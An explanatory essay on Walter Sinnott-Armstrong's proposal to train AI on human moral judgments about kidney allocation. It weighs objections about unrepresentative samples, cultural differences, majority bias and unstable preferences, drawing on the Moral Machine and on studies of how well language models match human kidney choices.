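# Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's proposal to train AI on human moral judgments: objections and replies

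## The kidney project: turning survey answers into an algorithm

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a moral philosopher at Duke University, and colleagues in philosophy, neuroscience and computer science propose a way to build human morality into software. They would survey people about a moral problem, fit a statistical model that predicts their judgments, and then correct the model for ignorance, confusion and bias. This is a form of moral preference elicitation, which uses people's judgments of moral cases to model how they decide. The proposal's test case is the choice of who gets a scarce donor kidney.

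The main statement of the idea is *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (2021), by Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua August Skorburg, a philosopher at the University of Guelph. Most of the experiments also involve Jana Schaich Borg, who studies social cognition at Duke, and Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Schaich Borg, Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer presented the project to general readers in *Moral AI* (Penguin, 2024). Its sixth chapter works through the kidney case, according to a review on Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site. OpenAI has paid for related research at Duke. In *Predicting moral decisions*, heise reported one million dollars over three years, ending in 2025, while Duke's grant record, *Making Moral AI*, gives the dates as July 2022 to June 2026.

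Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg put the number of people in the United States waiting for a kidney at roughly 100,000. Living and dead donors supply far too few kidneys, so doctors and hospitals often have to choose between patients. They mostly go by medical compatibility, age, health, the quality of the organ and time on the waiting list. Many people in the team's surveys also wanted to count factors such as the number of dependents, a record of violent crime, and whether the patient's own behaviour caused the disease. Medicine alone cannot settle whether these factors should count.

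### Why neither a moral theory nor raw data will do

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg reject the two obvious ways to get morality into a computer. The top-down approach derives a verdict from general principles and the facts of a case. The bottom-up approach finds a pattern in a large number of cases that people have already judged.

They object to the top-down approach partly because each candidate principle has problems. A program that minimised suffering and death over the long run might do so by killing everyone now, and even a more moderate version would need to know how every option affects everybody. Absolute rules are easier to code, but an absolute ban on lying forbids the lie that saves a friend from an assassin. W. D. Ross's list of basic duties and Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's four principles of medical ethics allow exceptions, which makes them more plausible. But they are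 also much harder to program, because "justice" and "autonomy" are too vague to code and the lists contain no rule for deciding which duty gives way when two conflict. Their biggest objection is that someone has to pick the principles, moral theorists disagree about them, and nobody has a good way to justify one choice over another.

For the bottom-up approach, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg imagine perhaps a thousand people who each describe a hundred moral problems in their own words and judge a hundred problems that others wrote. Researchers then train a deep neural network to predict the verdicts from the wording. They call this "unsupervised" learning because the programmer supplies no moral categories. This is not the usual sense of the word, since the network trains on human verdicts. The approach needs an enormous amount of data, because any word might matter, even "a" or "the". It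 is also opaque. The network could predict that people will call an act wrong without giving a reason that a human would recognise, and a patient passed over for a kidney deserves a reason. Language models, which train on vast quantities of text, have weakened the first objection since 2021, but they have done less to weaken the second.

In the hybrid approach, as in the top-down one, researchers tell the machine in advance which features of a patient may count, but they get those features from surveys rather than from a theory. The machine then learns how much weight to give each feature from people's choices in particular cases, as in the bottom-up approach. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg concede that "supervised bottom-up" might be the more accurate label, and it probably is, because the method uses terms from moral theory but none of its principles.

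### The steps of Artificial Improved Democracy

They call the method Artificial Improved Democracy, or AID. It is democratic because it is based on surveys of the public, and improved because errors are corrected at the end.

The researchers begin by asking people open-ended questions about which features of patients should and should not influence who gets a kidney. Answers about what should count supply the model's categories, and the other answers show what to leave out. The plan is to survey the general public, doctors and hospital administrators. Such a survey can establish which features people believe matter morally but, as Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say, not which ones really do. It also turned up some features that the researchers had overlooked.

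The raw answers are vague and repetitive, so the researchers edit them by merging duplicates, clarifying the wording and filling gaps with features that ethicists have proposed. Because editing can introduce the researchers' own assumptions, a new group of participants checks the edited list and may add or remove features. This process produces separate lists of relevant, irrelevant and controversial features. In the team's preliminary results, the vast majority of participants wanted to exclude race, gender, sexual orientation, religion, political beliefs, wealth and reliance on government assistance. Almost everyone accepted urgency, waiting time, the likelihood of success, age, current health and life expectancy. Participants disagreed about mental health, criminal record and dependents.

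To choose between patients, an algorithm needs a weight for each feature as well as a list of features. The researchers could ask people for these weights directly, but people seem to be worse at reporting weights than at naming features. They are instead given pairwise comparisons in which one feature favours one patient and another feature favours the other. Skorburg, Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer (2020), in *AI Methods in Bioethics*, give an example in which two patients need the same kidney. Patient A is 34, with two dependents and a history of three alcoholic drinks a day, and patient B is 46, with one dependent and no history of drinking. On the team's website, participants could also choose to flip a coin, which helps to show when they see no significant difference between two patients.

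The number of possible conflicts grows very fast as features are added. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) described patients by only four features with three possible values each, which already makes 81 different patients and 6,561 ordered pairs. Participants judged 60 pairs in a session. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg hope to manage this by asking only about the most informative conflicts, but this may help less than one would expect. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) tested the approach on simulated participants. When the simulated preferences changed drastically and the cases had many features, choosing each question based on earlier answers did no better than choosing at random, and sometimes did worse.

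"Preference" is a slightly misleading word for what these surveys collect. Boerstler and colleagues asked participants who *should* get the kidney, not who they would give it to. In this literature, preferring patient A means judging that A ought to get the kidney, whatever one's own interests or sympathies. Keswani and colleagues say that "judgments" would also work, but they use "preferences" to match usage in computer science. Representing these judgments with a "utility function", which is just a score for each option, does not make anyone a utilitarian. For example, the score can go down for past misconduct, which a utilitarian would not count in itself.

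With the judgments in hand, the researchers fit a model to each person's answers, test it on cases that they held back, and refine it. The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for contests between two players. In the version that Boerstler and colleagues fitted separately for each participant, every feature has a weight, and the log-odds that the person chooses A over B are the sum of each weight times the difference between A and B on that feature:

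log [ P(A) / P(B) ] = w₁(A₁ − B₁) + w₂(A₂ − B₂) + …

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone's weights are 0.8 for each decade of life gained, 0.5 for each child and −0.3 for each daily drink before diagnosis. Patient A would gain two decades, has no children and took four drinks a day. Patient B would gain one decade, has two children and did not drink. A's extra decade adds 0.8, having two fewer children subtracts 1.0, and four more drinks subtract 1.2. The sum is −1.4, which converts to a probability of 1/(1 + e^1.4), or about 0.20, that this person chooses A. The model also shows how much each feature contributed. If A had not drunk, the sum would have been −0.2 and the probability about 0.45.

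This transparency comes from adding up separate weights, and people probably don't do that. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg doubt it themselves. They mock subtracting kilograms of fault from kilograms of dependents, and point out that a patient's children might count for less, or not at all, if the patient had a conviction for child abuse. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) supports their doubt. It reports interviews with 20 members of the public about kidney choices, in which 10 used thresholds or other non-linear treatments of a feature. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. For such a person the sum above is wrong, because B's second child should add nothing. Counting "has children" once makes the sum −0.9 and the probability of choosing A about 0.29.

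The team's newer models try to build this in. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, split the decision into two stages. The model first edits each feature by a learned rule, which may cut the feature off at a threshold, shrink it or drop it, and may depend on the patient's other features. It then combines the edited features by a fixed rule such as Bradley-Terry. On kidney data, these models matched or beat the accuracy of earlier ones while remaining readable. So the objection to simple weights is a good one, but it applies only to a particular formula, and AID can use a different one.

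So far the procedure only predicts what people actually say. The correction step is meant to turn that into the idealized judgment, the one a person would make if free of ignorance, confusion and bias, so that the model can stand in for what philosophers call an ideal observer. To correct for bias, the researchers leave out the features that people themselves reject. To correct for ignorance, they would give participants different amounts of information and measure how the judgments shift, and for confusion they would vary how many features a participant must consider at once. The researchers offer these as rough suggestions and had not tested all of them. An optional last step, aggregation, combines the individual models into one for a group. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg note that there are several competing ways to do this and that it is unclear which is best.

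### A trial run in a simulated kidney exchange

*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020), co-written by Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer, is the most complete attempt to get from survey answers to an allocation. It concerns kidney exchanges, which serve patients who have a willing but incompatible donor. If a husband cannot give a kidney to his wife, and a sister cannot give one to her brother, the two pairs may be able to swap donors. With many pairs, there are too many possible swaps for a person to search, so exchanges already use algorithms to find them.

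Freedman and colleagues first asked 100 people, recruited through the online marketplace Mechanical Turk, to name four attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to take into account and four that it ought not. Participants named age as a proper consideration 80 times, health behaviour such as diet or drug use 53 times, general health 44 times and dependents 18 times. The researchers acknowledge that mentioning age as an example in the instructions likely inflated its count. They kept the top three attributes and gave each two values: 30 or 70 years old, one drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. These values make eight patient profiles and 28 possible pairs. A new group of 289 participants judged all 28 pairs, which produced 8,092 judgments.

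The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the whole pile. In their version each profile has a score, and the probability that a participant picks one profile over another is its score divided by the sum of the two. (This is the earlier formula again, with the logarithm of the score in place of the weighted sum.) They set the top score at 1:

| Age | Drinking before diagnosis | Other health | Score |
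|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | rare | healthy | 1.000 |
| 30 | rare | cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | frequent | healthy | 0.103 |
| 70 | rare | healthy | 0.070 |
| 30 | frequent | cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | rare | cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | frequent | healthy | 0.011 |
| 70 | frequent | cancer in remission | 0.003 |

The model thus gives a young, healthy light drinker about an 81 percent chance of being chosen over an otherwise identical patient with cancer in remission. The researchers also estimated scores from the three attributes alone. The published table appears to attach some of those scores to the wrong profiles, but when they are put in the same order as the scores above, each attribute multiplies a patient's score by a consistent factor: about 0.29 for cancer in remission, 0.13 for heavy drinking and 0.09 for being 70. On the log-odds scale, those are weights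 of roughly −1.2, −2.0 and −2.4.

Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties. Their algorithm first finds the largest number of transplants the pool allows. Then, among the sets of swaps that reach this number, it selects the one with the highest total score. It never gives up two low-scoring patients to save one high-scoring patient. This restriction is sensible because the survey only asked people to choose between two individual patients, so their answers don't show how to weigh the number of patients saved against the patients' merit.

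Even as a tie-breaker, the ranking had a large effect. The researchers simulated five years of daily matching 20 times, with and without the scores. Both versions matched about 62 percent of pairs overall. Without the scores, every profile fared about equally well, but with them the top profile got a match nearly twice as often as the bottom one. Almost all of the difference fell on pairs whose blood types make matches scarce, such as those with a type O patient. Replacing the scores with nearly equal numbers in the same order (1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on) barely changed the results. For this use, errors in the weights therefore do little harm unless they reorder the profiles, which could decide who gets a transplant.

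The study shows that survey answers can be turned into an algorithm for allocating kidneys, and Freedman and colleagues call it a proof of concept that no hospital should adopt as it stands. It is a weaker test of AID than it may look. Freedman and colleagues fitted one pooled model, whereas AID calls for one per person. They also did not try to correct anyone's judgment, apart from leaving out attributes that people rejected, so the algorithm was based on something close to a raw opinion poll.

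Critics have raised four main objections to methods of this kind, often without Sinnott-Armstrong's group in mind. First, survey respondents do not represent the people the decisions affect. Second, moral judgments differ between cultures, and a model built from one population's answers may impose them on another. Third, combining people's judgments can build the majority's prejudices into the algorithm at the expense of minorities. Fourth, even a correct prediction of what people would judge under better conditions does not show that the judgment is justified.

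## The Moral Machine comparison: unrepresentative samples and cultural differences

The Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere launched in June 2016, is the best-known attempt to find out what the public wants a machine to do in a moral dilemma. Visitors see a self-driving car that cannot avoid killing someone and click on the outcome they prefer. In undated interviews with the journalist Richard Sergay for the Templeton World Charity Foundation, Sinnott-Armstrong said that the MIT group had done for cars what his own team did for kidneys. The car study had far more participants and also compared countries, so it is useful for examining what can go wrong when researchers base a machine's morals on a crowd's answers.

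### Forty million decisions about cars

In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Each session presented 13 dilemmas in which the car could spare one group of characters by killing another. The groups differed in features such as age, sex, fitness, social status, number and species. To measure the effect of a feature, the researchers compared how often people spared characters with and without it, averaging over everything else. The probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than that of sparing old ones. This was one of the three strongest preferences, along with sparing humans over pets and more lives over fewer. People had weaker preferences for women over men, athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people.

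Participants came to the Moral Machine site on their own rather than being recruited. Awad and Dsouza recall in *Inside the Moral Machine* that they intended the site only as a companion to another paper, and that it crashed thirty minutes after launch. Visitors could share a summary of their choices on social media, which helped the site spread. Of the roughly 586,000 who gave demographic information, only 27 percent were women. Most users were men, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties.

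Awad and colleagues checked whether this skew mattered. They split respondents by age, education, gender, income, politics and religion, and no split reversed any of the nine preferences they measured. They also reweighted the American answers to match census data on gender, age, income and education. The direction and order of the effects stayed the same, except for the very small preference between passengers and pedestrians. These results are fairly reassuring, but reweighting only corrects for the traits that researchers measure. A woman of sixty who seeks out a website about fatal car crashes may not judge like other women of sixty. Collecting a huge number of decisions from the same kind of people makes the random error tiny (the standard error on the age effect is 0.0008) but doesn't reduce this bias.

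Even with a perfect sample, the format of the questions may affect the answers. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) replied to Awad and colleagues that people appear to want lives treated unequally because of the trolley-style format of the questions. They reported studies with a revised format that challenge that finding. They were criticizing the Moral Machine, but many of the kidney surveys also make people choose one of two patients. The coin-flip option on the kidney team's website partly addresses this worry.

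The comparison between countries produced the study's most famous result. Awad and colleagues took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and grouped them by how similar their preferences were. Three clusters emerged:

| Cluster | Countries | How its preferences differed |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America and much of Europe | The reference point for most of the comparisons below |
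| Eastern | Many Confucian and Islamic countries, such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Pakistan | Much weaker preference for the young and for people of higher status |
| Southern | Latin America, France and some territories with French influence | Stronger preference for the young, women, the fit and people of higher status; weaker preference for humans over pets |

The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the more its moral preferences differed from American ones (a correlation of 0.49). People in more individualistic countries cared more about saving the larger number. In countries with more economic inequality, respondents treated rich and poor characters less equally.

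These are mostly differences of degree. The scores measure how far each cluster lies from the average country, so a low score for sparing the young does not mean that people wanted to spare the old. In nearly all countries, for example, respondents favoured women to some extent. But differences in how much weight people give each feature can change the outcome when features conflict.

The Moral Machine therefore illustrates two separate objections to building a model from survey answers. A sample may misrepresent its own population, as a group of mostly young, educated men misrepresents the United States. Even a perfectly representative sample of Americans may misrepresent Japan. Better sampling within a country solves only the first problem. Awad and colleagues accept that the first objection applies to their own data, which they say policymakers should not treat as "the final word on societal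 preferences".

### Who answers the kidney surveys

The kidney samples are weaker than the Moral Machine's in nearly every way. Freedman and colleagues found participants through Mechanical Turk, and Boerstler and colleagues used Prolific, another site where people answer surveys for pay. Boerstler and colleagues improved on the Moral Machine by recruiting equal numbers of men and women, but they only accepted people who had completed at least 50 earlier tasks on the site and had an approval rating of at least 98 percent. They recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, asked each for 600 answers over two weeks, and analysed only the 19 and 52 people who gave at least 300. The results therefore come from experienced survey-takers who were willing to choose between hypothetical kidney patients hundreds of times.

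Small samples are less of a problem for testing whether AID can model one person, which requires many answers from each participant rather than many participants, but they are a serious problem for any claim about the public. If 52 people split evenly over a case, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so the real split in the population could easily be 40 to 60. Even this calculation is optimistic, because it treats Prolific users as a random sample of the public.

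Schaich Borg acknowledged the problem in the Templeton World Charity Foundation interviews, calling the people available through Mechanical Turk "a very select sample". The team's remedy was a website where anyone in the world could judge kidney cases. This would widen the pool, but participants would still be self-selected, as they were for the Moral Machine.

The participants also had nothing at stake, and Boerstler and colleagues say that doctors or kidney patients might answer differently. This may not be a defect, because AID is meant to produce impartial judgments, and someone who has spent six years on the waiting list is hardly impartial about whether waiting time should count. But a person who has never met anyone on dialysis may not know what six years of waiting is like, and AID is meant to correct that sort of ignorance. It would be sensible to survey both groups and see where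 they differ.

There is much less evidence about cultural differences. Boerstler and colleagues say that their samples, which came mostly from the United States, were not representative or diverse enough to generalise from. None of the team's kidney studies described so far compares countries, so we cannot tell from them whether people in Japan or Brazil would give a patient's age the same weight as Americans do. The Moral Machine results give some reason to doubt that they would, because the country clusters differed sharply on age, a feature that almost all of the team's participants wanted to count. But those results concern car crashes, and the differences could be smaller or larger for kidney allocation.

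### Local models for local moralities

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg do not claim that their sample represents everyone. They note that a different sample might give a different result even where the vast majority of participants agreed, as they did that race and wealth should not count. They plan to survey doctors and hospital administrators, and when they discuss extending AID to other scarce treatments, they call for representative surveys of many kinds of stakeholders. Such surveys are the right answer to the first objection, and survey researchers know how to run them, but so far they are only planned. Surveying different groups also raises the question of how much weight a surgeon's answers should get relative to a taxpayer's. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say only that the public's values deserve a place, partly because the public pays for public hospitals.

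Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg reply to the objection about culture that AID does not need people to agree or assume that moral judgments are universal. Researchers could combine individual models into group models and compare them. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest that this might explain why people in the United States and the United Kingdom disagree about some issues and not others. For instance, if a British model gave past drinking half the weight that an American model did, everybody could see that the two groups disagreed about how much past drinking should count.

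In the Templeton World Charity Foundation interviews, Sinnott-Armstrong went further and argued that communities may keep their differences. He imagined people in North Carolina wanting a murder conviction to count against a kidney patient and people in California disagreeing. He would let each state follow its own view for some years and watch what happens. Californians might see law-abiding patients die while murderers got kidneys, and North Carolinians might realise that their rule mainly hurt Black patients. The two states might never agree, and he was not sure that this would be so bad.

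He described this as a "principles and parameters" view of morality. Almost everyone accepts the principle that one should not cause death without an adequate justification or excuse, but communities differ over the parameters, such as what counts as adequate. Schaich Borg also expected both universal similarities and local differences. Her version of the system would tell users how their judgment compares with their own earlier choices and with those of their local group, their profession and the whole population.

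This works well enough for two communities with one hospital each, but not for a hospital with a mixed population, which most large hospitals have. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one group of local residents subtracts 1.0 from a patient's score for a serious conviction and another group subtracts nothing. A patient with such a conviction leads the other candidate by 0.7 on everything else. The first group's model puts this patient 0.3 behind, and the second group's model puts the patient 0.7 ahead. Comparing the models shows that this single weight causes the disagreement, but the surgeon still does not know which model to use.

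Kidney exchanges make the difficulty worse because one set of swaps might include patients from different places, such as North Carolina and California. Schaich Borg pointed out that the United States has several exchanges and that each could adopt its own policy, but every exchange would still have to choose one policy for all its patients. She said that finding a way to represent everyone's views properly was the part of the project that made her most nervous. Conitzer treated this as a voting problem, which is probably the best approach, but it means that comparing group models is only the start of an answer.

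Local rule also needs limits, which local surveys seem unable to supply. Sinnott-Armstrong said that it would be "horrendous" for a state to refuse kidneys to African Americans. But AID identifies biases largely by asking people which features they reject, so if a well-informed community still accepted racial preference, its corrected model could keep it. In a milder and more realistic case, an accurate model of a very unequal country might favour patients of high status, given what Awad and colleagues found about inequality. Sinnott-Armstrong can still object to such a model because he believes that a single morality applies to all humans whether or not they recognise it, but that belief, which may well be true, does not come from the surveys.

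### Language models as substitute respondents

Representative surveys in many countries would cost a great deal. Language models already train on text by an enormous number of people, so their answers might serve as a cheaper substitute. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence on whether this would work, although its aim was to measure how well models match human values. John Dickerson had earlier worked with Sinnott-Armstrong on the simulated kidney exchange. Hadi Hosseini of Penn State led the new study, which the team presented in June 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, according to the university's news release (Fetzer (2026), *Who gets the kidney?*).

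They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, three versions of Gemini, two DeepSeek models, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3. Developers have since released much stronger models, which may behave differently. The researchers compared the models' answers with people's answers from three earlier studies, all co-written by Sinnott-Armstrong: Freedman and colleagues' survey, from which they used the pairs; Boerstler and colleagues' study, from which they used the repeated cases; and *Indecision Modeling* (2021), by Duncan McElfresh and colleagues, in which 132 people each judged 40 pairs.

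The models mostly agreed with people on easy cases. When two patients differed only in age or drinking, the models tended to choose the younger patient or the lighter drinker, as most people did. They agreed with people less about dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer dependents. The models differed more from people when features conflicted. On the cases that divided Boerstler and colleagues' participants, most models often chose the patient that the majority had not chosen. The models gave more weight to years of life gained and hours of work after the transplant, while people gave more weight to waiting time and obesity.

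Some models also based every choice on a single feature. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. Human judgments were much more evenly divided. By Freedman and colleagues' estimates, a healthy 30-year-old who drinks heavily has only about a 60 percent chance of being chosen over a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drinks. A model that always picks the lighter drinker would go against the majority's choice here. A model that always picks the younger patient would match it, but would still be a poor substitute for a human sample because it would hide how many people disagree.

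This lack of variety appeared throughout the results. Across 14 test questions, about 17 percent of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2 to 6 percent of each model's answers. The models' answers also showed little doubt. When Dickerson and colleagues offered the option of flipping a coin, the models rarely chose it, whereas people often did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more than the other models did, but far less than people did. Rewording the option, for example as "Both patients are too similar", made little difference overall.

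Training on human answers narrowed the gap. The researchers fine-tuned four smaller open models on 30 answers from each of McElfresh and colleagues' 132 participants, 3,960 in all, and tested them on each person's remaining 10. The best, Qwen 3 14B, predicted 77 percent of forced choices correctly, up from 58 percent before fine-tuning, and 66 percent, up from 45 percent, when the coin flip was available. The fine-tuned models also began to flip coins, but more than 60 percent of their flips came where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than three quarters of the cases where the person had flipped.

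Fine-tuning is therefore a poor way to avoid surveys, since it needs survey answers. It also had no clear advantage over simpler methods. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, reached 78 percent on the forced choices using only the same human data. Because the test answers came from the same 132 people as the training answers, the improvement does not show that the models could predict anyone else's answers. Dickerson and colleagues note that their human data come mainly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, so a model trained on those data would need a separate test before anyone used it to represent the moral judgments of people in Jakarta or Lagos.

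## Pooling judgments: majority bias and the treatment of minorities

Even a perfectly representative survey about which patient should receive a kidney would produce thousands of conflicting judgments. Critics raise two objections to combining such judgments into a single model. First, most people may be prejudiced, in which case the model will treat some patients unfairly, such as members of a despised ethnic group. Second, even if nobody is prejudiced, respondents with an unusual view may lose every disagreement, so that their answers make no difference. The remedies can conflict, because a rule that gives more influence to outvoted people also gives more influence to a racist minority.

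*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) puts the complaint about prejudice well, although it criticises not Sinnott-Armstrong's project but Delphi, a model that Jiang and colleagues trained on crowdsourced moral judgments. In a contest that Francis Galton described in 1907, the average guess at the weight of an ox came very close to the truth. The paper argues that moral questions have no answer anyone can check this way, and that an average of moral judgments often just reflects the majority's view. In parts of Europe, for example, most people hold anti-Roma views, and a model could learn those views from their answers.

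The objection holds even if moral questions have right answers. Averaging guesses of the ox's weight worked because some people guessed too high and others too low. Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and three co-authors suggested in 2017 that pooling moral judgments might also cancel out individuals' idiosyncratic mistakes, and it probably would. But a prejudice that most people share pushes the average in one direction, and asking more people does not correct it.

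### One model from 1.3 million voters

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built a system that pools people's moral judgments about self-driving cars. Their data came from the Moral Machine and contained 18.3 million pairwise comparisons by 1.3 million voters, or about 14 each. For each voter, they fitted a model with a weight for each of 23 features, using a formula closely related to Bradley-Terry. They then averaged the weights over all voters to get a single summary model. They did this in advance because a car in an emergency has no time to evaluate a million models. The car would score each option with the summary model and choose the one with the highest score.

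Once Noothigattu and colleagues have averaged the weights, the choice of voting rule hardly matters. They proved that the option with the highest score wins, or at least ties, under any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never makes an option lose because it gained support. Many familiar voting rules meet these conditions.

They also tested whether the summary model was faithful to the voters. On dilemmas with two options, it agreed with a vote among the voters' individual models 98.2 percent of the time. A vote between two options is decided by simple majority, so averaging almost never overruled the majority on these data. The figure does not measure whether the choices were morally right.

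### How often a minority gets its way

Suppose 60 percent of people think a kidney should go to the patient with more dependents, and 40 percent think it should go to the patient who would gain more years of life. Patient A has more dependents, and patient B would gain more years. If people vote on each case, A gets the kidney every time, however large B's advantage in years. The minority decides a case only when the two patients have the same number of dependents, so the majority has no preference.

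Averaging the weights gives dependents a weight of 0.6 and years a weight of 0.4. B now wins when the difference in years is more than 1.5 times the difference in dependents. Both differences must be in scaled units because years and dependents are not directly comparable. If one unit is one dependent or five years, and A has two more dependents, B must gain more than 15 extra years to win. If one unit were ten years instead, B would need more than 30. The scale cannot be determined from the survey answers because nobody in either group trades one feature against the other, so whoever sets the scale helps decide who gets the kidney.

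Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analysed this kind of averaging in general. They were criticising Noothigattu and colleagues' method, not AID. Their model has a majority and a minority, and everyone in a group has the same weights. They treat each group's weights as an arrow of length one and assume that the differences between options are equally likely to point in any direction. The minority's share of the disputed cases then depends only on angles:

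minority's share = angle between average and majority ÷ angle between minority and majority

In the example, the majority's arrow points along the dependents axis and the minority's along the years axis, so they are 90 degrees apart. The average lies 33.7 degrees from the majority's arrow, so the minority wins 33.7/90, or about 37 percent, of the disputes. That is far better than losing them all, but less than the minority's 40 percent share of the population. The shortfall grows as the groups' views become more opposed. At 150 degrees apart, the same minority would win about 26 percent of disputes, and at 170 degrees only 11 percent.

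Fairness does not always require a proportional share, though. If the 40 percent wanted to count race against patients, they should not win any of the disputes.

People may also misreport their views to influence the result. If both groups do this, the minority can lose every dispute. In the example, the majority can report a weight of 0.75 on dependents and −0.67 on years, as though a longer life counted against a patient. Its false weight on years (0.6 × −0.67) cancels the minority's true one (0.4 × 1), so only dependents count, and the minority cannot do better by changing its report. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever the groups reach a stable position like this, the majority wins every dispute. When the groups are similar in size and their views are nearly opposite, there is no stable position.

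Strategic answering is not much of a worry for the kidney surveys so far, because the paid participants had nothing to gain from it and did not know how others would answer. It would matter more if answers on a public website set real policy, since a patients' group could then organise its members to answer in its favour.

Feffer and colleagues consider other ways to combine the weights. Taking the median of each weight removes the incentive to lie, but the majority wins every dispute even when everybody is honest. In the example, the median weight on years is zero. Picking one person at random and following their judgments also rewards honesty, and the minority wins exactly 40 percent of disputes on average. But this method ignores everyone else, and it would be hard to defend to a patient who was denied a kidney because of the draw. Feffer and colleagues conclude that a better formula is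 not enough and that people may also need ways to debate their differences.

### Leaving out the features that people reject

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg reply to the complaint about prejudice by arguing that people often reject their own prejudices. AID leaves out the features that most participants reject, such as race, gender and wealth. A participant who does not know a patient's race cannot count it directly, even unconsciously. This is an advantage over Noothigattu and colleagues' system, which gives weight to gender and profession because the Moral Machine's dilemmas included them. Noothigattu and colleagues themselves question whether such features should decide who lives.

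Leaving out race does not remove its influence if other features carry the same information. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg give the example of postcodes, which correlate with race and wealth. They propose measuring the remaining bias by comparing a Black patient's and a white patient's chances of getting a kidney, "other features being equal", and then correcting for it. This requires data on race, so the system as a whole cannot be blind to it. They still expect some bias to remain.

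The difficulty is deciding which other features should be equal. A model that does not use race gives the same score to any two patients who match on everything it does use, including postcode, so comparing such patients would never reveal bias. The researchers would have to match patients only on features that ought to count, such as urgency, and let postcode vary. The decision is easy for postcode, which hardly anyone thinks matters in itself, but harder for waiting time, which almost all participants wanted to count. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg note that some patients are diagnosed earlier because they have better doctors. A long wait may then be partly a result of better care, and researchers cannot tell from the data whether it should still count in full.

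The proposal has a bigger gap where the majority does not recognise its own bias. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want to help people apply their own standards. This works for people who disapprove of racism yet are slightly racist in practice, but not for a majority that sincerely believes Roma patients should come last.

Less obvious cases are probably more common. Boerstler and colleagues included obesity among the features in their second study. Participants might count it because they expect the transplant to work less well, or because they look down on fat people, and their choices would look the same either way. Experiments could help separate these motives. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg already propose varying life expectancy independently of age and health to find out which of these factors people care about. Researchers could likewise state each patient's chance of a successful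 transplant and see whether obesity still counted. If it did, someone would still have to decide whether that was prejudice.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg leave room for such decisions, since they say one could also exclude features on grounds other than the survey. A law against racial discrimination would be an obvious example. This is the sensible solution, but it brings back part of the top-down approach, in which someone has to choose the principles.

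### Modelling each person separately

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg can answer the objection about outvoting by saying that AID models each person separately and does not need to pool judgments. A doctor could consult a model of her own judgments, and no one else would outvote her. But this reply works only if people's judgments are stable enough to model.

Boerstler and colleagues tested whether people's moral judgments are stable. Their team included Sinnott-Armstrong and Hoda Heidari, who also co-wrote the critique of averaging. The study repeated six cases in each of its ten sessions, changing the order of the patients and features so that people would be less likely to notice. For these cases, the researchers measured response stability, which is how often a person gives their most frequent answer to a case. Because there are two patients to choose from, it cannot fall below 50 percent.

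Among the 52 people analysed in the second study, average stability was at least 99 percent on three easy cases and between 85 and 88 percent on three hard ones. Only five were perfectly stable on all six. Haste does not seem to explain the instability, since people took longer over answers that differed from their usual choice. They were also less stable when their own model gave the two patients similar scores, which suggests that they found many of these cases hard to decide.

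The researchers then fitted a separate model to each session and checked how often two models would choose the same patient across all possible pairs. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed 79.6 percent of the time, and models of different people agreed 73.4 percent of the time. People seemed to agree with themselves only about 6 points more than with strangers, which appears to be evidence against using individual models.

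The comparison makes people look less consistent than they are. Each same-person model came from a single session of at most 60 answers, whereas each model used to compare different people drew on all of that person's sessions. Models built from so few answers disagree partly by chance. To measure this effect, Boerstler and colleagues simulated people who always followed a fixed rule, and models of their separate sessions agreed only 88.6 percent of the time. By that standard, more than half of the disagreement between a real person's sessions could come from the method.

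Some participants also differed from each other much more than the averages show. The models of the two most similar participants agreed on 96.1 percent of pairs, but those of the two least similar agreed on only 49.8 percent, no better than chance. A pooled model would have to overrule one of those two people about half the time, so separate models matter a great deal for them.

People don't always answer the same case the same way, which makes it harder to tell even what the majority wants. In one hard case, patient A would gain 10 years, had one elderly dependent and had waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no elderly dependents and had waited three years. The patients also differed in weight and expected working hours. Patient A received 52.9 percent of the responses. Average stability was 86.4 percent, meaning that people departed from their usual answer 13.6 percent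 of the time (misprinted in the paper as 14.6).

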